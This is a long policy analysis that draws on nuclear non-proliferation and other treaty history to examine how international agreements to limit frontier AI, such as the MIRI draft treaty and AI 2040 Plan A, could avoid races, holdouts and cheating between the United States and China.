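Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world was to give up nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) quotes Homi Bhabha warning a 1956 conference of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". When talks on the treaty began in 1965, India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to a drunkard emperor who banned drinking. In West Germany, the finance minister Franz Josef Strauss called the proposed treaty a new Versailles, and companies feared that foreign inspectors would learn their industrial secrets.

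The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 did little to answer these complaints. It mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no duties. In September Mexico proposed amendments that would oblige the nuclear powers to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on a list of disarmament measures, including an end to all testing and manufacture of nuclear weapons.

The co-chairs accepted much of this in weaker form. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it. Article VI commits every member, rather than the nuclear powers in particular, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It omits Mexico's list of measures. Sweden later secured the words "at an early date", the closest Article VI comes to a deadline.

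Non-nuclear governments won other concessions too. The August draft had no end date, but the final treaty ran for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. It also allowed for a review every five years. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection, which meant that a West German company would not be the only one with inspectors in its plants. These inspections would not uncover a secret bomb programme, since both countries already had bombs.

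Weiss describes Articles IV and VI as two bargains without which there would have been no treaty. A non-nuclear country could use Article IV at once, by building a reactor or buying fuel, but it could only complain if the nuclear countries failed to deliver on Article VI.

Article IV also worked against the treaty's purpose. Weiss explains that West Germany wanted to be free to develop its nuclear industry to just below the threshold of a weapon, and that the article's wording allowed enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Any member could therefore lawfully produce the material for a bomb. Iran later cited the article to defend its enrichment programme.

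### Why India refused anyway

India objected publicly that the treaty did nothing to stop the five from building more weapons, had no real link to disarmament, hampered peaceful uses and placed inspections only on countries without the bomb. Articles IV and VI were supposed to meet these complaints. *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, uses government papers from April 1968 to show what officials were writing in private.

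M. A. Husain, India's representative at the Geneva talks, treated the refusal as already decided. He advised the delegation not to propose amendments, because that might imply that India would sign if they were accepted. He thought the argument about the five's growing arsenals was hard to sustain, since most governments saw the treaty as a way to stop the bomb spreading to new countries, but he recommended keeping it to justify the decision. He also advised against overemphasizing the threat from China, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India more protection.

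A committee of senior officials rejected some of Husain's advice but not the decision. It told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament language and then say that the language did not go far enough. P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. The treaty would let China expand its arsenal but bar India from building one if it joined. India abstained in June when the General Assembly approved the text by 95 votes to 4.

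By the spring of 1968, then, a better Article VI would probably not have brought India in. The papers show that a government may keep arguing over one clause after refusing for another reason. They do not show that India's earlier demands were insincere, because officials wrote the papers after three years of disappointing talks. Weiss thinks India's position was probably fixed once it became clear that the reference date would include China and exclude India. Before offering a concession, a drafter should ask whether the follower would sign if it got everything it has publicly asked for.

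### What the bargain achieved

About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some of the difference is due to alliances with the United States, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest rather than the treaty.

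Progress on disarmament is harder to judge. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its own. Because Article VI sets no numbers or dates, the nuclear powers can claim to have complied while other members accuse them of breaking it.

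The non-nuclear members also gave up their best means of applying pressure. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely in return for political commitments on disarmament, when they could have extended it for a fixed period and made the next extension depend on results. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Many frustrated members have turned to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

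Weiss records that suppliers cut off nuclear trade with India for decades because it had stayed out, which slowed its power programme. But in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their ban, although it had still not joined. India had kept its weapons and regained the trade, which made the penalty for refusing look smaller to anyone considering it.

The treaty could survive India's refusal because only the three nuclear powers that backed it could stop it taking effect. India's absence also didn't make the treaty pointless for the others, as China's absence would for an AI agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* raises the treaty as a possible model for AI, but it fits countries far from the frontier much better than a close rival.

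### Pakistan and the fissile material cut-off

Negotiators have failed for three decades to agree on a treaty that would ban making more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The General Assembly called for one in December 1993. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban, but left open whether it would cover material that countries already had. The conference decides by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block a decision. It has held negotiations on the ban for only a few weeks, in 1998. In May 2009 it adopted a plan to start them, but Pakistan has blocked them since.

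Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing material. India also keeps several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection and could use it for weapons. The 2008 exemption added to Pakistan's worry because it let India import uranium for its power stations and keep more of its own for bombs. Pakistan wants a treaty that reduces existing stocks as well.

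The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in early 2010 that Pakistan had 70 to 90 warheads and India 60 to 80, so Pakistan did not appear to be behind. Its concern was how many India could make later. A drafter who counted only finished weapons would have missed that concern, just as one who counts only released AI models would miss a rival's half-empty data centres.

Both countries kept building nuclear weapons. By early 2025 the institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Independent estimates of Pakistan's plutonium for weapons rose from about 100 kilograms around 2010 to about half a tonne in the early 2020s.

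A follower might prefer to delay a ban so that it can catch up first. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country has 8 tonnes of material and makes 0.1 tonnes a year, while its rival has 4 tonnes and makes 0.3. A ban on production today would leave the first country with twice as much as its rival. If the rival blocks the ban for 20 years, both will have 10 tonnes, and their combined stockpiles will have grown from 12 tonnes to 20.

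The countries that most wanted a ban had little left to give up, because by 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced or arranged an end to production for weapons. Timerbaev made much the same point about the 150-kiloton test limit. For Pakistan the ban would have been a real sacrifice, and under the 1995 mandate it would have received nothing in exchange except the chance to raise the subject of stocks during the talks.

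### China and permanent second place

A cap on new AI chips that left existing ones alone would put China in a position much like Pakistan's. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, but the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The cap would therefore preserve a gap in computing power that is much wider than the gap between the models.

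In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In the earlier example, a threat that takes 12 off the value of staying out would lower it from 44 to 32, making second place, at 35, acceptable. But a country that signs because of a threat has an incentive to leave once it no longer fears that threat, so either the threat must last as long as the agreement or the terms must improve.

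Chinese statements support their premise. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported how Chinese experts reacted to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. The experts said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance.

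Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a private exchange with a counterpart in Beijing about how Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to begin coordinating on nuclear arms. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. The remark points to a deeper fear than losing a ranking, and better treaty terms may not reassure someone who sees arms control as a step towards national decline.

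As with India in 1968, it is unclear from these statements what China would accept. China may really want equal rights, or it may be using them as a respectable reason to refuse any limit while it catches up. A drafter could learn more by privately offering an equal ceiling and seeing whether Chinese officials discuss the details.

They would also want to know whether the United States would keep its side of an agreement. A commentary from Fudan University, written after the two presidents met in May 2026, took Washington's inconsistent messages about chip exports as a sign that it was torn between keeping its technological lead and its access to foreign markets. The United States reversed its policy on the H20 chip within months in 2025. China will value a concession less if a future administration can withdraw it.

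### Whether a larger lead makes agreement easier

Many Americans who want an agreement also want to increase the lead that China resents. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he would therefore keep the lead as large as possible while seeking coordination with China in steps, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

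*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes the fuller case. It says that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The paper argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also claims that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. Its other reason, unrelated to talks, is the concern that the Chinese Communist Party would use leading AI for repression and military power. Anthropic gains commercially from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, but a neutral observer could share these concerns.

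Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* also says China is much more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that no effective deal is possible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals, so the United States must first change those conditions.

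Suppose a wider lead halves the follower's chance of catching up, from 30 to 15 per cent. In the earlier example, the value of staying out falls from 44 to 32, so the follower accepts a second place worth 35. But if the agreement freezes the gap, a wider lead also makes second place worth less. If it is now worth only 28, the follower still refuses. The Council's mechanism works only if the leader does not use its whole new advantage to demand better terms, and a leader that has just gained bargaining power will find that difficult.

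Roussel and colleagues' model of a leader and a laggard does not support the argument either. With the values used earlier, when the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the laggard joins a pause only if the loss from a catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times the value of victory. When the leader's chance rises to 95 per cent, that threshold rises to about 3.9 times, so the laggard is slightly less willing to pause. In the model, the further behind the laggard starts, the more it gains by racing while the leader pauses. The Council could reply that a real laggard two years behind could not overtake the leader during a short pause, a limit the model does not include.

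Advocates of a larger lead seldom say how large it should be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to any limit. As national security adviser, Jake Sullivan set the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. No measurement can show that a government has met such an aim, so the aim cannot be a condition for starting the next phase.

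The American lead may also be less fragile than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely, for example by training on the outputs of their models. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and slow down too. On this estimate, the United States could slow its own companies without first getting China to sign an agreement, and could then offer China better terms. The figures depend on judgements about how much copying helps, and an error of a few months would matter when the lead is only six or seven.

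Pressure also encourages the follower to build outside the system. Rhodium Group writes that the American chip controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. It cites an analysis suggesting that Huawei's total output of computing power will be only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both can be right, because China may be trying harder as a result of the controls and still be a long way from replacing American chips.

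A threat is also less useful once the leader has carried it out. In November the United States stopped Chinese AI companies from renting advanced American chips abroad, and Hong Kong's technology share index fell 13 per cent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Washington can no longer threaten that measure, but it can offer to lift it if China signs. That would be a reward, which is closer to the bargain of 1968 than to throttling.

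Some analysts, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole effort. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that countries far behind both powers could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing set them alone. Few of these countries could train a frontier model soon, but some supply chipmaking machines, memory or data centre sites, and a cap would be hard to enforce without their help.

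### Later deadlines for latecomers

One remedy gives followers more time to qualify. When countries adopted the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, some companies and governments had already spent heavily exploring the deep seabed for metals. A resolution adopted with the convention gave these "pioneer investors" exclusive rights to explore an area. France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four mostly Western business groups could qualify if they had spent at least $30 million by 1 January 1983. Developing countries had until 1 January 1985.

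Each applicant also had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the new international seabed authority would reserve one of the two sites for itself or for developing countries. Latecomers could therefore benefit from a pioneer's survey even if they never qualified as pioneers.

Negotiators later extended the deadline for developing countries, and China registered in 1991 and South Korea in 1994. The leaders were less satisfied. The United States refused to sign, partly because of the terms on mining, and had already passed its own law for licensing seabed mines. None of the four business groups registered. Easy terms for followers had helped to drive out a leader, which could mine outside the agreement as readily as any latecomer. Nobody was yet mining the deep seabed commercially, so the case is weak evidence of how hard countries would race for a right of immediate value.

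A later deadline can also create a rush where there was none. Suppose a follower has a 10 per cent chance of training a qualifying AI model within a year, or 15 per cent if it hurries. As before, the status is worth 100 and hurrying costs 25. Hurrying raises the expected value of the status by only 5, less than it costs, so the follower keeps its pace. If the drafter allows three years instead, the chances might be 40 per cent, or 80 per cent if it hurries. Hurrying then adds 40, more than it costs, so the follower rushes.

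Giving latecomers extra time to comply with a limit is safer than giving them extra time to earn a privilege. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals start each set of cuts ten years after everyone else. China and India still stayed out at first, but joined in the early 1990s, after richer members had set up a fund to pay for replacements. The protocol also banned trade in these chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join sooner.

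India behaved very differently here than in 1968, when it wanted security against China, which no fund could have provided. This time it wanted money and technology to replace some refrigerants, and other countries could supply them.

The ten-year delay allowed China to greatly increase its output of CFCs, the main chemicals covered, before its limits began. But the delay ran from fixed dates, so a country could not extend it by joining late. If an AI agreement instead gave each new member ten years from the day it joined, a country that waited until 2033 to join would be exempt from limits until 2043.

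### Equal ceilings instead of frozen shares

Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American and British totals for capital ships in 1922, and many of its naval officers resented the ratio from the start. In 1934 Japan asked for a common upper limit for all three navies. The Americans and British refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended two years later. The fixed ranking had lasted about fifteen years and saved a great deal of money, but it had not changed what Japan wanted.

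The United States made the same demand after SALT I left it with fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, when Congress asked for equal numbers in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250. The Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove far more, but the two totals were already close enough to make equality easier to accept. The United States never ratified the treaty, although both sides largely kept to it for several years.

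AI computing power is nowhere near equal. The table starts from the estimate of 16 to 1 and shows what each country could hold.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Equal ceiling at the leader's level | 16 | Up to 16 | Up to 32 |
| Equal ceiling of 4 | 4 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
| Leader frozen, follower allowed a quarter as much | 16 | Up to 4 | Up to 20 |

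An equal ceiling either requires the leader to give up most of its chips or lets the follower add many more. Letting the follower add chips could nearly double the world's total, even though the agreement is meant to slow AI down. The follower would also have to be able to get the chips, so a ceiling of 16 would be of little use to China if American export controls stayed in place.

The leader and follower could more easily agree on an equal limit for the size of a single training run. Since 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in under a month, a follower with far fewer chips than the leader could still reach a common limit of that size. Both could then train models of the same scale, though the leader could use its other chips to train more models or run more copies of each. Despite that inequality, a government can defend a common limit at home more easily than a clause giving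 its rival 16 times as much.

### Sharing the benefits

A follower may care less about its rank if it gets much of what the leader's technology produces. Sharing also lowers V, the value of coming first. But the most valuable thing to share may be the capability that the agreement restricts.

Nuclear history shows how badly this can go wrong. Before the treaty, the United States promoted peaceful nuclear technology abroad through its Atoms for Peace programme. Weiss reports that more than a thousand Indian scientists took part in American nuclear research between 1955 and 1974. American heavy water went into the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. The terms of the sale required peaceful use but did not provide for inspections.

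Sharing access to a frontier AI model raises the same problem, because a developer can train its own model on the model's answers. A leader could instead share narrower things, such as medicines designed with AI, revenue, or methods for making models safer. It could also let scientists in other countries use a model through servers it monitors.

A follower that depends on someone else's servers can lose access overnight, as Chinese companies that rented chips did in November. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly addresses this problem for nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve in Kazakhstan that members can buy from if politics interrupts their normal supply. An AI agreement could place shared servers in a third country, under rules that neither power could change alone.

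The size of the benefit should not depend on how much trouble a country could cause. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. A country with no such programme had nothing to freeze and received nothing, so a payment of this kind gives others a reason to start a programme first, even though the United States may have had no better choice at the time. Beccherle and Tirole's brinkmanship effect follows the same logic. Basing the benefit on population or income avoids this incentive, because no government will change either to get a larger share.

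### Revising the shares on a schedule

An agreement that cannot give a follower equality now can promise to reconsider the follower's share later, but the promise is worth little if the leader can block the change. Members of the International Monetary Fund review their shares, which determine most of their votes, at least every five years. In 2010 they agreed to move about 6 per cent of all shares to fast-growing and under-represented countries. The change needed 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which held more than 15 per cent, could block it. Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

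An automatic formula prevents this delay but can start a new race. If members will divide the next allowance according to how many chips each has in 2030, each can gain a larger share by installing more before then, and the review date becomes a future reference date. If they divide it according to need, each will exaggerate its needs, as Hughes feared the navies would.

A drafter can avoid both problems by writing the new shares into the original text. The follower's limit might rise from one-sixteenth of the leader's to one-eighth in 2029 and one-quarter in 2031, whatever either has built by then. Neither country could improve its share by building faster. But the leader would know when its advantage would shrink, and might train as many models as possible beforehand or leave the agreement just before the largest step. Smaller steps every few months would give it less to gain by acting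 before any one of them.

The follower's increases could also depend on inspectors finding that it had kept to its limit. Suppose cheating would gain it 2, inspectors would catch it half the time, and a country caught cheating would lose every increase still to come. If increases worth 10 are still to come, a cheater loses 5 on average, so the follower complies. When only 3 remain, the average loss falls to 1.5, which is less than the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile. The drafter should therefore leave a large increase until last, and decide what a country would still lose by cheating after receiving it.

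## Testing the triggers in current AI roadmaps

Several groups have published plans for limiting frontier AI, and a drafter can ask the same five questions about each: what triggers the next phase, what date is used to determine developers' positions, what developers may do before then, what the leaders keep, and what latecomers get.

### The draft treaty's line at entry into force

The most complete text is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation.

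| Question | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| What starts the limits | Entry into force |
| When positions count | Models on the day of entry into force; chips in a register due within 120 days |
| What developers may do before then | Articles II to XV place no limit on earlier training or purchases |
| What leaders keep | Existing models, with some further training, and their chips under monitoring |
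| What latecomers get | The same caps, and "a presumption of approval" when buying chips from other members |

The weak point is the cutoff date for models. Under Article II(7), "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" counts as post-training, which means further training of a finished model. Article IV limits a post-training run to 10²³ FLOP, but nothing limits the size of the model that the developer starts from. If the agreement is expected to enter into force on 1 January 2029, a company that finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2028 can keep the model. A rival that misses the date by a week may not train anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the size. The cutoff is in the future, and any developer can see it coming by following the ratification votes. Both the value of qualifying and the scope for hurrying in the rush inequality are therefore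 large.

Scher and colleagues exempt existing models because anyone can download the weights of many of them, so no government could stop people using those models. They count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. This is a good reason to exempt models that are already public, but not private models or models that companies will train while legislatures debate the agreement. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with their argument against delaying a pause. They say governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones.

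Chips create less of a rush because the draft gives nobody a quota based on the number they hold, and members can go on buying from one another. But every transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members, needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block it. A country that expects this has a strong reason to import as many machines as it can beforehand. The draft is stricter about machines than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer, which also makes the machines worth stockpiling.

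Article VI(7) lets the council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips but does not specify how to divide the total among producers. If producers expect their shares to be based on existing capacity, they will build more capacity before the council sets the limit.

One trigger in the draft is much better protected against a rush. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body can lower the compute thresholds immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Developers have no time to fit in a large training run before the thresholds drop, and neither power has to accept a permanent change it hasn't consented to.

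### Stages with no condition between them

Appendix C of the draft describes a slower route in six stages. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration and early monitoring. In the second stage, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and warn each other of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate caps and test ways to verify them. The full agreement applies in the fourth stage, researchers work on the problems of superintelligence in the fifth, and the world builds it safely in the sixth.

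The appendix does not specify what ends one stage and begins the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more burdensome steps "as political will increases". They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, so it would be unfair to judge it as treaty language, but a government that adopted it would have to define the triggers.

A vague trigger gives developers no defined threshold to race to. But they can already read the rules of the fourth stage, including the exemption for earlier models, and might have years to prepare while the first three stages run. The second stage would also let rivals see how close they were to each other while a larger model could still qualify for the exemption. This could lead them to cut back on safety, as in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues.

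A drafter could instead make the move to caps depend on progress in verification. The third stage might end, for example, once each country's inspectors had correctly identified what was running in nine out of ten test data centres in the other country. No developer could bring the caps forward by training a bigger model. A government that wanted to avoid caps could obstruct the tests, so the clause would also need a date after which the other side could act without waiting for them.

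*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has a similar gap. In its first phase, Safety, national laws would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, international institutions would make the restrictions last, and in the third, Flourishing, scientists would develop powerful AI that people can control. Each phase is defined by its aim, with no date or measurement by which a government could tell that it had ended. Countries that joined late would gain some benefit, because members would pool research in an international laboratory. But the plan starts with national laws, so a country that legislated promptly would hold back its own companies while those elsewhere continued. A common starting date would remove that disadvantage.

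### Plan A's deal, pause and restart

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

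In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, and a long negotiation follows. This order is sensible because no developer can improve its bargaining position by training a bigger model during the talks. Inspectors would probably enforce the halt by checking that chips only run existing models. A developer could still train a bigger model in the months before the deal, once a summit looked likely to succeed.

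The 2035 pause is harder to write as a treaty clause because the story gives both a year and a level of ability, and negotiators would have to choose one as the trigger. A fixed year would give every developer six years' notice to get as far as possible. If the trigger were a level of ability, the first country to reach it could stop the other just behind. An equal ceiling would avoid this by stopping the leader at the level of top experts and letting the follower continue to the same level under inspection.

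Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how to begin. According to Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with him, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because slowing American progress also slows China's. Without a joint starting date, there is no reason to rush for a place in the deal, but the leading country would have to act without a promise in return.

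An interim rule suggested in the same interview would have companies use, for example, 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. A company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and one with 100,000 could use 20,000. The rule has no threshold to cross, but it preserves the companies' ranking and rewards buying more chips.

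The plan's critics include accelerationists, who want faster AI development and some of whom dismiss the danger altogether. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", but that people can enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoid the risks. Another critic objected online that the plan would not stop researchers from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that this was overstated, because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The author added that banning researchers from sharing certain ideas would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the developers' safety claims.

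Others would prefer a much longer halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The author replied that this was a serious option and "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the usual argument against it, which is that any pause will probably collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasts, the greater the risk that someone builds superintelligence in secret.

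### How a pause runs out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by the economist Li Gan from November 2026, turns that worry into a model and applies it to pauses like the one in Plan A. It has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to draw level. In the simplest version,

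catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the amount of progress that comes from diffusion divided by the amount from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months.

Suppose both countries pause. The visible gap in capability stays the same, but both continue to install chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats early in the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

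Each country then compares four outcomes, to which the paper gives invented values.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month and the victim has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). Discovery leads to a race, which is worth 1.0 to the cheater. With these values, a country prefers to comply if m × w is at least 0.383. When w is 12 months, m must be at least about 0.032, and at that rate inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of finding the cheating in time.

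Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. It lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and a joint pause yields only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. Together, the two limits mean that the victim must have at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

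| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both also carry out the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The victim needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

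The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because so little of its 36-month pause remains that the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

A drafter should trust the direction of these results more than the dates, because *Agreements Have a Clock* describes its inputs as illustrative and small changes to them have large effects. The example assumes that governments think a race is less dangerous than it is in the paper's own scenario. With the scenario's figures, a race from the start has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible at first, and the pause is stable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research has made a race less deadly.

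The example also assumes that falling behind, even temporarily, is decisive. In the model, a follower that overtakes the frozen leader still does not finish first, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. If only finishing first matters, the follower has less to gain by cheating. Deterrence also offers limited protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring, anyone who cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

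### What this means for racing around Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. The pause in the main example is planned to last 36 months but holds only until month 18.9. The two are not directly comparable, because the example freezes AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A waits until AI matches top human experts. Waiting probably makes Plan A's pause harder to sustain. In the model, research at the higher level is ten times as fast for the same computing power, so a cheater would close the same gap in capability sooner.

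A follower that builds up its own research in the six years between the deal and the pause will depend less on diffusion. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of its initial progress instead of 81 per cent, then at the start of the pause it can catch up in 7.6 months, and the pause holds only until month 2.5. This would make the agreement harder to sustain, which would give the follower more bargaining strength.

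The leader might respond by trying to enter the pause further ahead. Halving the rate of diffusion, perhaps through better security, would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. But a bigger lead may improve the leader's odds in a race, and then the follower gains less from pausing. If the leader's share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 per cent and nothing else changes, the last month in which the pause holds falls from 18.9 to 10.8. This supports the earlier doubt about getting further ahead before making a deal.

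During the pause, both countries can keep racing to build data centres without breaking any limit on training. In the model, catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so it would stay at its starting level if the agreement froze the computing power available for research. A commenter in the discussion of Plan A proposed something close to this, with tight limits on the supply of chips instead of a large data centre building programme, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The MIRI draft's optional limit on chip production would have the same effect if the council used it, but for a long pause the limit should be automatic.

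Plan A's openness about research makes cheating easier to detect, so monitoring takes fewer resources. It may also help the follower learn from the leader, which shortens the time to respond. These effects work in opposite directions, and the model does not show which is larger.

### Who is ready when a limit lifts

The end of a limit is also a trigger, and it rewards whoever can move fastest that day. If computing power doubled every six months throughout Plan A's pause, each country would have about a thousand times as much in 2040 as in 2035. A country that started the pause with 16 times its rival's computing power would probably still have far more, and companies with many paying customers could have bought chips throughout. Unless the limit rose gradually, the largest training run could grow a thousandfold almost as soon as the pause ended.

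*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the most systematic account of exit conditions. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and it envisages raising that cap in steps. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental regimes and found that none sets conditions for ending because it has succeeded. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

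| What lifts the limit | Who is best placed | How they could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Whoever has the most idle or convertible chips | Build up in advance and lobby against renewal |
| Progress in safety research | Developers with money for research | Satisfy the wording of the test but not its purpose |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Developers ready to resume | Conceal incidents, while opponents might cause them |
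| A joint international AI project | Any state whose membership the condition requires | Hold out for concessions |
| Withdrawal by a member | The member that chooses the moment | Prepare first and give notice when ready |

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on progress in safety. Its limits might end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems, experts agreed that the methods worked for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. These conditions track the danger better than a date does, but a government could dispute each of them.

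Finke recommends postponing the choice. Governments would set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and would have five years to accept them. If they could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would give experts time to learn what a good test looks like while the cap is in force.

If the agreement lapses when talks fail, a country that expects to do better in a race has a reason to block a compromise. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects a payoff of 60 from a race and 50 from a careful relaxation. It can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Keeping the cap until everyone agrees would remove that incentive, but would let any country that wants a permanent freeze veto a change. A drafter could instead let the cap rise automatically by a small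 amount each year if the talks failed. The country with the most chips would gain a little from deadlock, but it could not use its whole advantage at once.

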